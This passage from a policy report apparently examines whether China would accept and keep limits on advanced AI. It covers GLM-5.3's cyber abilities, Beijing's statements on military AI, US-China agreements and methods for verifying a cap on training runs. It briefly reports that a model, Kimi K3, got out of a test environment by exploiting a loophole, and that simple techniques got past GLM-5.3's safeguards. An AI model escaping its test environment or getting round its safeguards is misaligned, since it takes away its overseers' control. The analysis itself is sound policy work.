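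### Zhipu's GLM-5.3

Zhipu introduced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights. It said that the model had become better at finding security flaws than the company had planned, and that it wanted to strengthen the safeguards first (Cornelißen, *GLM-5.3*, 2026). Zhipu missed its announced release date and published the weights on 28 August. A researcher at Concordia AI told reporters that, to the best of their knowledge, this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified delaying an open release on safety grounds (ChinaTechNews, *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*, 2026).

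The safeguards were still weak after two weeks. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) found that simple techniques got past them between 64 and 100 percent of the time in simulated tests. Anyone with the weights can also remove the safeguards, which the House Homeland Security Committee thinks would cost a few thousand dollars in computing.

Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, compared Zhipu's GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to trusted defenders five months earlier because it could build complete cyberattacks without human help. On one test of such attacks, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. On a separate set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 percent of trials and Mythos Preview in 6 percent, according to EconoTimes'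 *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

Other evaluators support the main finding. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged GLM-5.3 the best at cyber work of the open-weight models it tested, and about four months behind the American frontier. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the gap at six to seven months on its own index (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). An ability that an American company had kept from the public in April was free to download before the end of August.

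No Chinese regulator is publicly known to have reviewed GLM-5.3's cyber abilities or delayed its release. Zhipu tested the model with researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and with security companies such as Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) lists no government body among the testers. Officials could have privately asked for more time, which would fit the missed release date, but Zhipu gave only its own reasons for the delay.

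There was no review partly because the CAC's filing tests do not measure skill at cyberattacks, but the state also chose not to hold one. The commerce ministry had discussed limits on advanced models with Zhipu weeks earlier, and Chinese scholars had already proposed suitable limits. At a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested that frontier open-source technology should pass a security assessment and that the most sensitive technology should in principle stay closed. Huang Li, another scholar, would bar developers from publishing weights that could help someone find system vulnerabilities, a rule that would have prevented the release of GLM-5.3's weights.

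Cheung and Wang explain why Beijing holds back from restricting open models. These models help make up for China's shortage of computing power, because developers around the world improve them. They also give Chinese chip designers something to build for, and the government, banks and army can run them offline on classified data. A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing the weights changes little, since few people have the computers to use such a model at a dangerous scale and the United States already has better models.

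The engineer's argument is weaker for hacking than for most dangers. Cornelißen gives the minimum memory for GLM-5.3 as 217 gigabytes, which is far beyond a home computer but would fit on three or four data-centre chips that a criminal group could rent. In late September and early October, attackers used a Chinese-made tool running on a DeepSeek model to break into several large South Korean banks, according to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee.

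The state may also have gained from Zhipu's tests, which found 2,436 confirmed flaws in 269 software projects, including Android, Windows and macOS. Rules from 2021 require companies that supply network products in China to report flaws to MIIT within two days of learning of them. These reports help defenders, but Western researchers have found that MIIT's system also shares some of the reports with the Ministry of State Security. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that publishing the model gave defenders everywhere the same tool, but a government that wants both to fix flaws and to exploit them has little reason to stop a company from building such a model.

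Kimi K3 also got past a test environment in August by exploiting a loophole, according to the American company Frontier Security. Chinese officials do not appear to have responded publicly to this. Thorbecke (2026) writes in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that Beijing has dismissed some of the wider American warnings about AI as "fearmongering" and treats calls for slower development as an attempt to hold China back.

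### What each case cost the state

| Case | Cost to firms or researchers | Cost to the state | Main motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant listing, 2020 | About $34 billion not raised; three-quarters of its value by 2023 | Some growth; paper losses for state investors | Financial risk; control of a powerful founder |
| Alibaba and Didi, 2021–22 | Fines of 18.2 billion and 8 billion yuan; Didi's New York listing | Growth, jobs, investors' confidence | Competition; control of data |
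| Limits on gaming, 2021 | A small share of revenue; nine months without new approvals | Very little | Children's welfare; social control |
| Bitcoin mining ban, 2021 | Closure, sale or removal of machines, with much evasion | Local electricity income | Control of money; saving power |
| Gene editing, 2018–21 | Prison for He; an end to clinical use of edited embryos | A scientific first with no clear military use | Ethics; China's reputation |
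| Nvidia chips, 2025 | Tens of thousands of planned chips | Some AI progress in the short term | Independence from American suppliers |
| Manus sale, 2026 | A $2 billion deal | Foreign investors' confidence | Keeping an asset |
| Overseas access, 2026 | Registration and possible licences | Little so far | Mostly keeping an asset, with some concern about misuse |
| GLM-5.3 release, 2026 | A two-week delay that Zhipu said it chose | None | The company's own safety concerns |

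The party-state's power over large companies is very well documented. The state has cancelled listings, removed apps and blocked sales, and the companies complied once the order was clear. It did not give up a lasting military or strategic advantage for the sake of safety in any of these cases. The Nvidia order comes closest, but there the state was trading one advantage for another.

These cases can't settle whether Beijing would make such a sacrifice, because most of them never required one. Nobody had offered China anything in return for stopping Zhipu, and a government that holds back alone may fall behind. Under an agreement, a rival would also give something up.

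China has accepted limits on nuclear testing alongside its rivals. It carried out its last announced nuclear test in July 1996 and signed the treaty banning such tests two months later, though it has never ratified it. The other main nuclear powers signed too. China had first finished a series of tests for new warheads, so it gave up less by stopping. The United States has since accused China of testing in secret, which China denies. The precedent shows that Chinese leaders can limit their own military when rivals accept the same limit. It also suggests that they will want to finish the work they most need before they stop.

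The final export catalogue could be a small test of whether the state is equally willing to hold back AI firms. If the ministries applied the ban on malicious-code technology to general models as capable as GLM-5.3, Zhipu could not publish its next model, and Beijing would lose some of the influence abroad that open models bring.

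## What China has said and agreed about limiting advanced AI

Chinese officials have called for limits on advanced AI since at least 2018, and by 2026 Xi himself was doing so. Most of these calls are speeches or papers that Beijing issued alone and could quietly drop. On a few points, China has endorsed the same wording as other governments, which would make a later breach easier to identify. It is hard to find a case where any of these statements changed what the army or the AI companies did.

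### A ban on weapons that few armies would want

In April 2018 China submitted a paper on lethal autonomous weapons to a group of government experts in Geneva. The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that already restricts landmines and bans blinding lasers. China listed five basic characteristics of the weapons it had in mind:

- **Lethality:** the weapon carries enough force to kill.
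- **Autonomy:** no human intervenes or has control during the entire task.
- **Impossibility of termination:** nobody can stop the weapon once it has started.
- **Indiscriminate effect:** it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- **Evolution:** it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

The same week, the Chinese delegation said it would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. Elsa Kania pointed out at the time that the PLA Air Force had published details of a contest for autonomous drone swarms that day. In 2022 China used the five characteristics again to define "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. It called other autonomous weapons acceptable if they could comply with the laws of war and people could suspend them at any time.

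A weapon apparently needs all five characteristics to be unacceptable, because if one were enough, lethality alone would rule out a rifle. The full list would forbid very little, as applying it to some real and hypothetical weapons shows.

| Weapon | Lethal | No human role in the task | Unstoppable | Indiscriminate | Evolves | Forbidden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple anti-personnel landmine | Yes | Yes, once laid | Usually | Yes | No | No |
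| Drone that circles an area and attacks radars | Yes | Yes, after launch | Depends on the model | No | No | No |
| Swarm that finds and attacks enemy vehicles, with an abort command | Yes | Yes, after launch | No | No | No | No |
| The same swarm with no abort command and the ability to keep learning | Yes | Yes, after launch | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Robot that kills anyone it meets, can't be stopped and teaches itself new methods | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

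The fourth weapon would alarm most people, but the ban does not cover it because it still distinguishes vehicles from everything else. It also fails China's test for an acceptable weapon, since nobody can suspend it, and China has proposed no rule for weapons that fit neither category. The word "entire" creates another gap, because an officer who confirmed the first of fifty targets would have taken part in the task, and the weapon might then no longer count as autonomous.

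The robot in the last row would endanger the army that used it, and a protocol to the Geneva Conventions that China joined in 1983 already prohibits indiscriminate attacks. The PLA would therefore give up almost nothing under the ban. It could keep its decision-support software, because a program that recommends a strike is not a lethal weapon and a person still gives the order.

In China's defence, it supported a binding ban in principle, while the United States and Russia opposed one. A broad definition of the banned weapons could also cover missile defences that many navies rely on, which have to fire faster than a person can react. But a government worried about those systems could have exempted them by name and still banned swarms that learn.

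### What China supports at the UN and what it declines to sign

In its December 2021 position paper on military AI, China urged all countries, and major powers in particular, to develop military AI prudently and not to seek absolute military advantage through it. It also called for human control of weapons and warned against using immature technology that could do serious harm. These principles could apply to decision-support software as well as to weapons, but China did not name any system it would give up.

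Sun Lei, China's deputy permanent representative to the United Nations, made much the same appeal in September 2026. According to The Straits Times, Sun urged governments to approach military AI cautiously to avoid strategic miscalculation and an arms race. In the years between the two statements, the PLA published thousands of requests for AI systems. Those requests don't contradict "prudently", because almost any purchase could be prudent. For the same reason, other governments can learn little from the appeal about what the PLA will do.

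When other countries have proposed something more definite, China has often held back. In December 2023 the UN General Assembly voted 152 to 4 to ask the secretary-general for a report on autonomous weapons, and China was one of 11 countries that abstained. It prefers to discuss these weapons in the Geneva group, which decides by consensus, so any member can block a result. In 2024 China joined the consensus behind two General Assembly resolutions on AI, one of which it had drafted, but both deal only with non-military uses.

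China's record on declarations about military AI is similar. It backed a modest "call to action" at a conference in The Hague in February 2023. It attended the follow-up conference in Seoul in September 2024 but did not endorse the more detailed "blueprint for action" that about 60 countries supported there. It has also not joined a political declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023. At the third conference, in Spain in February 2026, China refused to sign, but so did the United States, and only 35 of 85 countries signed.

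### Human control of nuclear weapons

The most specific military limit that China has accepted concerns nuclear weapons. Before Xi met President Joe Biden in California in November 2023, the *South China Morning Post* reported that the two were about to pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and nuclear command. At the meeting, they agreed only to hold talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024, where the Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement.

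On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this statement in their accounts of the meeting. MIRI lists it as a promising signal and summarises it as an agreement that AI should not have control of nuclear weapons.

That summary slightly overstates the promise, which covers only the decision to use the weapons. Either country can still use AI to analyse satellite warnings, suggest targets or guide a missile. If a faulty model wrongly detected an incoming attack and Xi had five minutes to respond, he would still make the decision, so China would not have broken the promise.

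The promise also required little of China, since a leader who has spent years bringing the army under personal control is unlikely to want a computer to decide on nuclear war. Still, the other side also published the Lima sentence, unlike China's papers on autonomous weapons, and could hold Beijing to the wording. The sentence did not cover the autonomous weapons that the newspaper had mentioned a year earlier.

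### Xi's speech and the security minister's essay

Chinese officials have warned about uncontrolled AI at the UN and other international meetings for several years. In July 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". That November China signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments agreed that international cooperation was the best way to address many AI risks. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned against "reckless competition among countries".

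On 17 July 2026 Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control". Xi's personal authority gives this statement more weight than an ambassador's speech. Officials below him can now cite it when they propose a safety rule, and would find it awkward to oppose one openly. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. But he did not say that any company should train a smaller model or delay releasing one, and risk was only the second of his four points. The first was openness and innovation-driven development.

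A promise of "human control" is also less demanding than it sounds. A developer could keep building more capable models for years and claim at each step that people were still in charge. The promise limits development only if the government also decides what a company must prove before building a more capable model, and Xi left that decision to others.

Minister of State Security Chen Yixin published an essay on 13 September, a day after Anthropic's chief executive called for slower AI development. Chen wrote that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure. In The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke notes that the minister did not mention human extinction. The essay's first concern was harm to social stability from deepfakes,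 influence operations and "cognitive warfare", and its second was cyberthreats that make it easier to steal sensitive data.

One would expect these fears from a minister who runs an intelligence service. They might lead the ministry to support tighter control of what the public can do with AI. But like officials' worry about Mythos during the export talks, they give China as much reason to build such models as to slow down.

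### The *Qiushi* essay on an intelligence explosion

On 16 November 2026 the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, went further than the minister had. *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026), published under the byline Qing Yuan, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. It added that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect and might even threaten human survival.

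Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports his view along with some reasons for caution. Readers may take the essay as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy. Some Chinese readers understand 智能爆发 more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence, which need not mean AI that rapidly improves itself. The essay also does not call for slower development.

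Sheehan's claim is about language, and it seems right. TC260's frameworks had already described similar behaviour, but those are technical documents, whereas Party officials read *Qiushi* to learn what the leadership thinks. A theory journal is unlikely to print a warning about human survival if the leadership considers the subject foolish. *Qiushi*'s website republished the passage in a shorter article on 27 November, after Xi had met President Trump in Shenzhen, so the editors evidently did not regard it as a mistake.

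The rest of the essay supports the view that policy has not changed. The warning takes up one sentence in a long paragraph that also covers deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and faulty military algorithms that could escalate a conflict. The author wants "red lines" but doesn't name any, and asks governments to leave industry reasonable room to experiment. A second *Qiushi* article on 27 November repeated the advice to begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. A government that expected an intelligence explosion soon would probably not begin with these subjects.

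The author recommends starting with easy subjects, which could help because officials who have worked together on flood warnings may find it easier to discuss training runs later. But this approach would postpone the hardest negotiations, and the author also complains that negotiations over AI standards often take years while the technology changes daily.

jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". If *Qiushi*'s warning reflected policy, officials would probably question such plans, but no regulator has publicly done so.

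### The September debate about slowing down

In September 2026, Chinese officials had to respond to a concrete proposal for slower AI development. On the 12th, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on how companies could pace the development of frontier models to gain time to manage the risks. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed it. Amodei also wanted Washington to tighten its restrictions on China and "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Amodei also asked for action against smuggling, Chinese use of data centres abroad and the distillation of American models.

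Amodei combined a slowdown with chip controls because if American companies slowed down while Chinese ones didn't, China would catch up and the Americans would soon feel they had to speed up again. Chip controls would slow China too, giving the Americans more time. According to Chen Qingrui's *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (2026), Amodei wanted any slowdown by democracies to stay within their lead over China. He told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China refused to slow down too.

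Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied on 14 September that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper AI governance. Guo called for open and inclusive development and did not say whether China would accept a limit that also bound the United States. The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) reports that a harsher editorial in the Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" whose real aim was to curb China's AI development. The editorial still treated losing control of AI as a real danger, arguing that excluding China would increase the risk.

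Chinese experts mostly saw the proposal as containment. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, as saying of AI companies in general that "they all want others to slow down while they keep running". Xin Qiang of Fudan University told Chen Qingrui that AI governance should not become a tool to lock in an existing lead. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, found a contradiction in Amodei's essay, which accepted that pacing AI would eventually require China's cooperation while asking for measures to hold China back.

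All these experts were speaking to a Party-run newspaper, which could choose whom to quote. But not all of them dismiss the danger, and an expert who believes in it can still distrust an American company's plan for reducing it. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, who pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models, had argued in April 2025 for trust between China and the United States so that they could "address the existential risks of AI".

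The episode is weak evidence about whether China would accept restraint. Two hypothetical Chinese leaderships, with invented values for each outcome, illustrate why. One fears uncontrolled AI and values a mutual slowdown at +10, while the other mainly wants to win the race and values it at −10. Both value tighter chip controls at −20.

| Proposal | Value to the fearful leadership | Value to the ambitious leadership | What an answer would reveal |
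|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual slowdown alone | +10 | −10 | The first accepts and the second refuses |
| Slowdown with tighter chip controls | −10 | −30 | Both refuse |

Both leaderships would refuse the combined proposal, so an outsider could not tell from a refusal which one was in power. A refusal would rule out only a leadership frightened enough to value the slowdown at more than 20. Beijing's response is therefore some evidence that its leaders do not expect a catastrophe soon, but almost no evidence about whether they would accept an equal limit.

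Nobody had made Beijing an offer. Amodei was writing for American companies and officials, and the American government also rejected the idea. Trump blamed "very negative forces" for the warnings and said "whoever wins AI wins". House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China. A better test would be for Washington to offer to cap the size of training runs in both countries for six months, without changing the chip rules. If China refused, its officials would find it harder to blame their refusal on containment.

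### What Trump and Xi agreed

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. The next day, Xinhua reported in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) that the two countries would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents. If a Chinese AI agent accidentally broke into an American hospital's network, for example, Beijing could use the channel to explain that it had not ordered an attack.

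*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts of this agreement, which match almost word for word. The main difference is in vocabulary. The White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese State Council wrote "AI". China's foreign ministry said it "respects" the American term, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026).

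Neither text limits what a country may build. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) describes China's one-page statement on the summit as light on details. The statement did mention a planned memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries. This could matter more for military AI than the dialogue because it would involve the PLA directly. On 26 September Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and would rather not cooperate with China on the technology. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) quotes him as saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

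Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump said that they "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails" for AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail on CNBC, as Reuters reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But Bessent described the understanding in three ways, and they would have very different effects:

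- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. This could cover a drone choosing a single target, and would restrict both armies severely.
- AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". This would allow a drone to choose its own target in a small clash, but perhaps not in an invasion.
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved." A general who gave the order to begin would satisfy this, even if software chose every target afterwards.

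The third version is the easiest to keep, because no army starts a major operation without a commander's order. It resembles the 2024 nuclear promise, which reserves the first decision for a person but does not cover the software that informs or follows that decision. The first version would be a real concession by the PLA, and probably a larger one by the Pentagon, which has just put frontier models on its classified networks.

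China's public record of the Shenzhen meeting is short and adds little detail, according to jacquesthibs. That doesn't necessarily mean Xi disagreed with Bessent's account. Officials may have thought there was nothing new to announce, since China has long said in public that people should control weapons. But if the PLA later fielded a weapon that broke one of Bessent's three versions, Beijing could reply that it had never agreed to that wording.

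Little is known about what happened next. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. AsiaOne's report does not mention the AI dialogue round planned for that month. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers can rent in data centres abroad. The *Qiushi* essay, published the same day, blamed export controls for destroying the trust needed to cooperate on military AI and joint risk assessment. Bessent insisted that the understanding on human involvement had "nothing to do with competition". Beijing has linked chip controls to limits on AI since at least the Geneva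 talks of 2024, and will probably ask for chips in return for any limit that would put it at a disadvantage.

### What it would cost Beijing to break its word

The grades below are judgements of how much China would lose if it went back on each statement or agreement and other governments found out.

| Statement or agreement | Form | What would break it | Cost to Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for banning the use of fully autonomous weapons, 2018 | China's own paper and a delegate's speech | Using a weapon with all five characteristics | Low for breaking the pledge itself, since no treaty followed; the killings would bring the real penalty |
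| Position paper on military AI, 2021, and Sun Lei's appeal, 2026 | China's own paper and a speech | Hard to say, because "prudent" has no agreed meaning | Close to none |
| Call to action on military AI, 2023 | Joint declaration, not binding | Plainly irresponsible military use | Low |
| Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, 2024 | Matching statements by both leaders | Letting AI decide on a launch | High, since rivals might change their own nuclear posture |
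| AI should "always remain under human control", July 2026 | Speech by Xi | Allowing a system that people can't direct or stop | Some embarrassment, mostly at home |
| Chen Yixin's essay, September 2026 | Minister's essay | Nothing, as it contains no promise of restraint | None |
| AI dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Matching statements by both governments | Missing a meeting, or staying silent after an incident | Low to moderate, and it recurs |
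| *Qiushi* essay, November 2026 | Party journal | Nothing, as it names no red line | None |
| Human involvement in military decisions, November 2026 | American officials' account | Depends on which of Bessent's versions applies | Low, because Beijing can dispute the wording |

China would face the largest penalty for breaking its nuclear promise, but its leaders also have the least reason to break it. Because they would gain almost nothing from a breach, the size of the penalty is weak evidence of their restraint. China has not promised to forgo anything that its companies or army clearly want, such as a larger training run or a better targeting system.

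The incident channel has a different merit. It resembles an instalment cost, because China would have to keep making honest and sometimes embarrassing reports. If an AI system escaped from a Chinese laboratory and American companies traced the intrusion, Beijing's use of the channel, or its silence, would be evidence within days of how credible its commitment was.

Bessent's sentence could be worth more if both governments published it at Miami in English and Chinese. Beijing could then no longer deny having agreed to it, and to get around it would have to violate it openly or argue about what "major" means.

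## How outsiders could check Chinese restraint

Other governments can punish a secret breach only if they discover it. China has previously promised to stop testing nuclear weapons, to stop hacking foreign companies for commercial gain, and to have no biological weapons. A large nuclear test is almost impossible to hide and hacking leaves some traces, but a biological weapons laboratory can look like any other laboratory. An AI agreement would share some features with each of these promises.

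### Nuclear tests

China carried out 45 known nuclear tests between 1964 and 1996, then stopped and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The treaty has never entered into force, because China, the United States and several other countries have not ratified it. Its monitoring network operates anyway, recording ground tremors, sound waves and radioactive particles at stations around the world. The network can detect an explosion equal to about 500 tons of TNT, roughly a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb.

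Nobody has publicly identified a Chinese test that large since 1996, and the dispute concerns smaller ones. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* that on 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, accused China of conducting a test on 22 June 2020 and preparing others with yields of hundreds of tons. DiNanno said China had used "decoupling", setting off the device in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. China's foreign ministry called the charge "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests. President Trump had said in October 2025 that the United States would do so.

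The public evidence doesn't settle the matter. The monitoring network recorded two very small seismic events that day, twelve seconds apart, but its head said these data alone could not establish the cause. The Norwegian foundation NORSAR found a signal from the area around Lop Nur, China's test site, that could have come from an explosion or an earthquake. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, compared images of one part of the site from before and after the date and saw no significant change, though the site is large. Decoupling in rock can make an explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller, according to a 2012 study by the US National Academies, so a 300-ton test could look like one of 8 to 15 tons. On-site inspections might resolve such a case, but the treaty provides for them only once it is in force.

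China has therefore kept the part of its promise that others can easily check. Fear of detection could explain this, but China's leaders may also have already finished the large tests they needed. If the American charge is true, China cheated where it expected to escape notice, and it stood to benefit because tests of a few hundred tons can help improve warhead designs. Rodgers and Bermudez also consider whether a safety experiment accidentally produced a small nuclear yield, and they add that the treaty never precisely defines a nuclear explosion. An AI agreement could have the same problem defining a single training run.

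### Hacking for profit

On 25 September 2015 Xi and President Obama promised that their governments would not carry out or "knowingly support" the hacking of companies' intellectual property for economic advantage. The pledge did not cover spying on governments. The American security company FireEye tracked 72 groups it suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. It counted more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016).

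The fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents met, so the pledge did not start it. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) attributes it to several causes, including Xi's military reforms, which centralised hacking units, and his crackdown on officers who used state resources for their own ends. Public reports had also exposed PLA hackers in 2013. The United States charged five PLA officers in May 2014 and was preparing sanctions in the weeks before the pledge. These pressures may have produced both the fall and the pledge. Thirteen of the groups were still breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after September 2015.

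In December 2018 American prosecutors charged two members of the hacking group APT10. According to the Justice Department, they worked for a company in Tianjin and acted in association with the local bureau of the Ministry of State Security. The deputy attorney general said the hacking violated the 2015 commitment, and that the department had announced three cases in recent months alleging crimes committed on behalf of a branch of the ministry (Justice Department's *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*).

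A common explanation is that the work had moved from the PLA to the ministry, whose hackers were harder to catch. The APT10 case supports this less than it seems to, because prosecutors dated the group's activity from 2006, long before the PLA's intrusions fell. FireEye's count would also miss skilful hackers, since it includes only intrusions the company could see. Still, the explanation is plausible, and there is a similar risk with AI. If China promised to limit its companies' training runs, the party-state could move the work to a military laboratory without any violation appearing in the companies' records.

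The pledge also depended on motive, which is very hard to prove. A stolen aircraft engine design can be used to build both airliners and bombers, and military-civil fusion exists to make such double use easier. Beijing could have said that it took the design for national security. An AI agreement that banned training "for military purposes" would have the same weakness. A limit on the size of training runs would avoid it, because the limit would apply whatever the purpose.

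### Biological weapons

China joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1984. The convention bans developing and stockpiling biological weapons but has no inspectors. Negotiators spent years on a protocol that would have added inspections, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly to protect its companies' secrets and its biodefence work. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that the technology made political agreement harder, since the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological agent.

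The State Department has said for years that China had an offensive programme before it joined the Biological Weapons Convention, and that the United States cannot tell whether China has ended it. It has also raised concerns about toxin research at Chinese military medical institutes. China says it complies, and demands that the United States account for American-funded laboratories abroad. The concerns may be justified, but a military hospital would also study a toxin to develop an antidote.

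Without inspections, even an honest government can't prove that it has kept its promise. If China has kept this one, it has earned little trust for it, which gives it less reason to keep the next.

### What an AI agreement would have to check

Large AI training runs are more visible than biological research because they need thousands of advanced chips, a lot of power and heavy cooling. Daley places them somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology in visibility.

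Suppose China and the United States agree not to train any model with more than 10^26 computing operations, one of the thresholds in China's October export draft. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can sustain very roughly 400 trillion operations per second in training. At that rate, reaching the limit would take about 69 million chip-hours. A cheater could get there in about 29 days with 100,000 chips, or about 290 days with 10,000.

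*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) breaks the problem of checking such a limit into three parts. Inspectors must confirm that the declared runs are what the developer claims, that known data centres are doing nothing else, and that there are no hidden data centres. A cheater would exploit whichever of these inspectors check least well. The main methods differ widely in how much help they need from Beijing.

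| Method | What it measures | What Beijing would have to allow |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | How many AI chips exist and where they are | Access to data centres and to Chinese chip factories |
| Satellite images | Buildings, cooling equipment and heat | Nothing |
| Power data | Large, steady electricity use | Access to grid companies' records |
| On-site inspection | Chips, wiring and sometimes the work in progress | Regular and short-notice visits |
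| Training records | Whether declared work accounts for the chips' time | Logs, meters, and re-running of some work |
| Tests of finished models | What a model can do | Nothing for open-weight models; secure access to the rest |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | What people involved know | Legal protection and a safe way to report |

### Counting chips

Inspectors could visit data centres, count the AI chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer following chips to searching for secret buildings, because few companies make the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates the final packaging of frontier AI chips, and that only three companies make the fast memory these chips need. If these companies reported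 every sale, new chips would be fairly easy to follow.

Existing chips are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch could trace 15.7 million of them to a particular company, and it attributed another 1.12 million to China but not to a specific company. If each of those 1.12 million performed as well as an H100, a tenth of them could complete the forbidden training run in under a month.

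Domestic production makes the count even harder. Huawei designs AI chips that are made by SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer, and no foreign company can report how many. Chinese planners are steering state-linked data centres towards domestic chips, so the share of China's computing power that outsiders can count will probably shrink. To compensate, Beijing would have to let inspectors into the factories of SMIC, a company the United States has spent years trying to hold back. One draft treaty would halt production at any factory that inspectors cannot track, and China would be unlikely to accept that for its own chip industry.

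For exported chips, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a less intrusive check. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within ten milliseconds means the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. Using several servers can narrow down the location. The method could reveal that a chip sold to Singapore is in Chengdu, though Scher and Thiergart warn that someone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its location. It could not reveal whether a games company or a nearby air force unit was using a chip in Chengdu.

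### Satellites and electricity

Satellite images are useful mainly because outsiders can take them without Beijing's consent. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling towers look odd beside such a small building. In one test, a computer program identified every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that size. Smaller sites are harder to spot because 1,000 chips can be cooled with the kind of chillers used by a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

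These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a government that did try might conceal between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, although the upper end would be difficult. That range includes enough chips for the 290-day run and, at its upper end, almost enough for the 29-day one. Their 10,000-chip figure rests on a single open study, and intelligence agencies may be better at finding hidden chips.

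Military-civil fusion makes overhead images less informative, because they don't show who is renting the machines inside a data centre. The "East Data, West Computing" project has put many large data centres close together in a few inland regions, where one more would attract little attention. Electricity records could help, since data centres use power steadily through the night, but Bitcoin mines do too. China's main grid companies are also state-owned, so a leadership that had ordered a secret training run could order them to alter their figures.

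### Visiting the site

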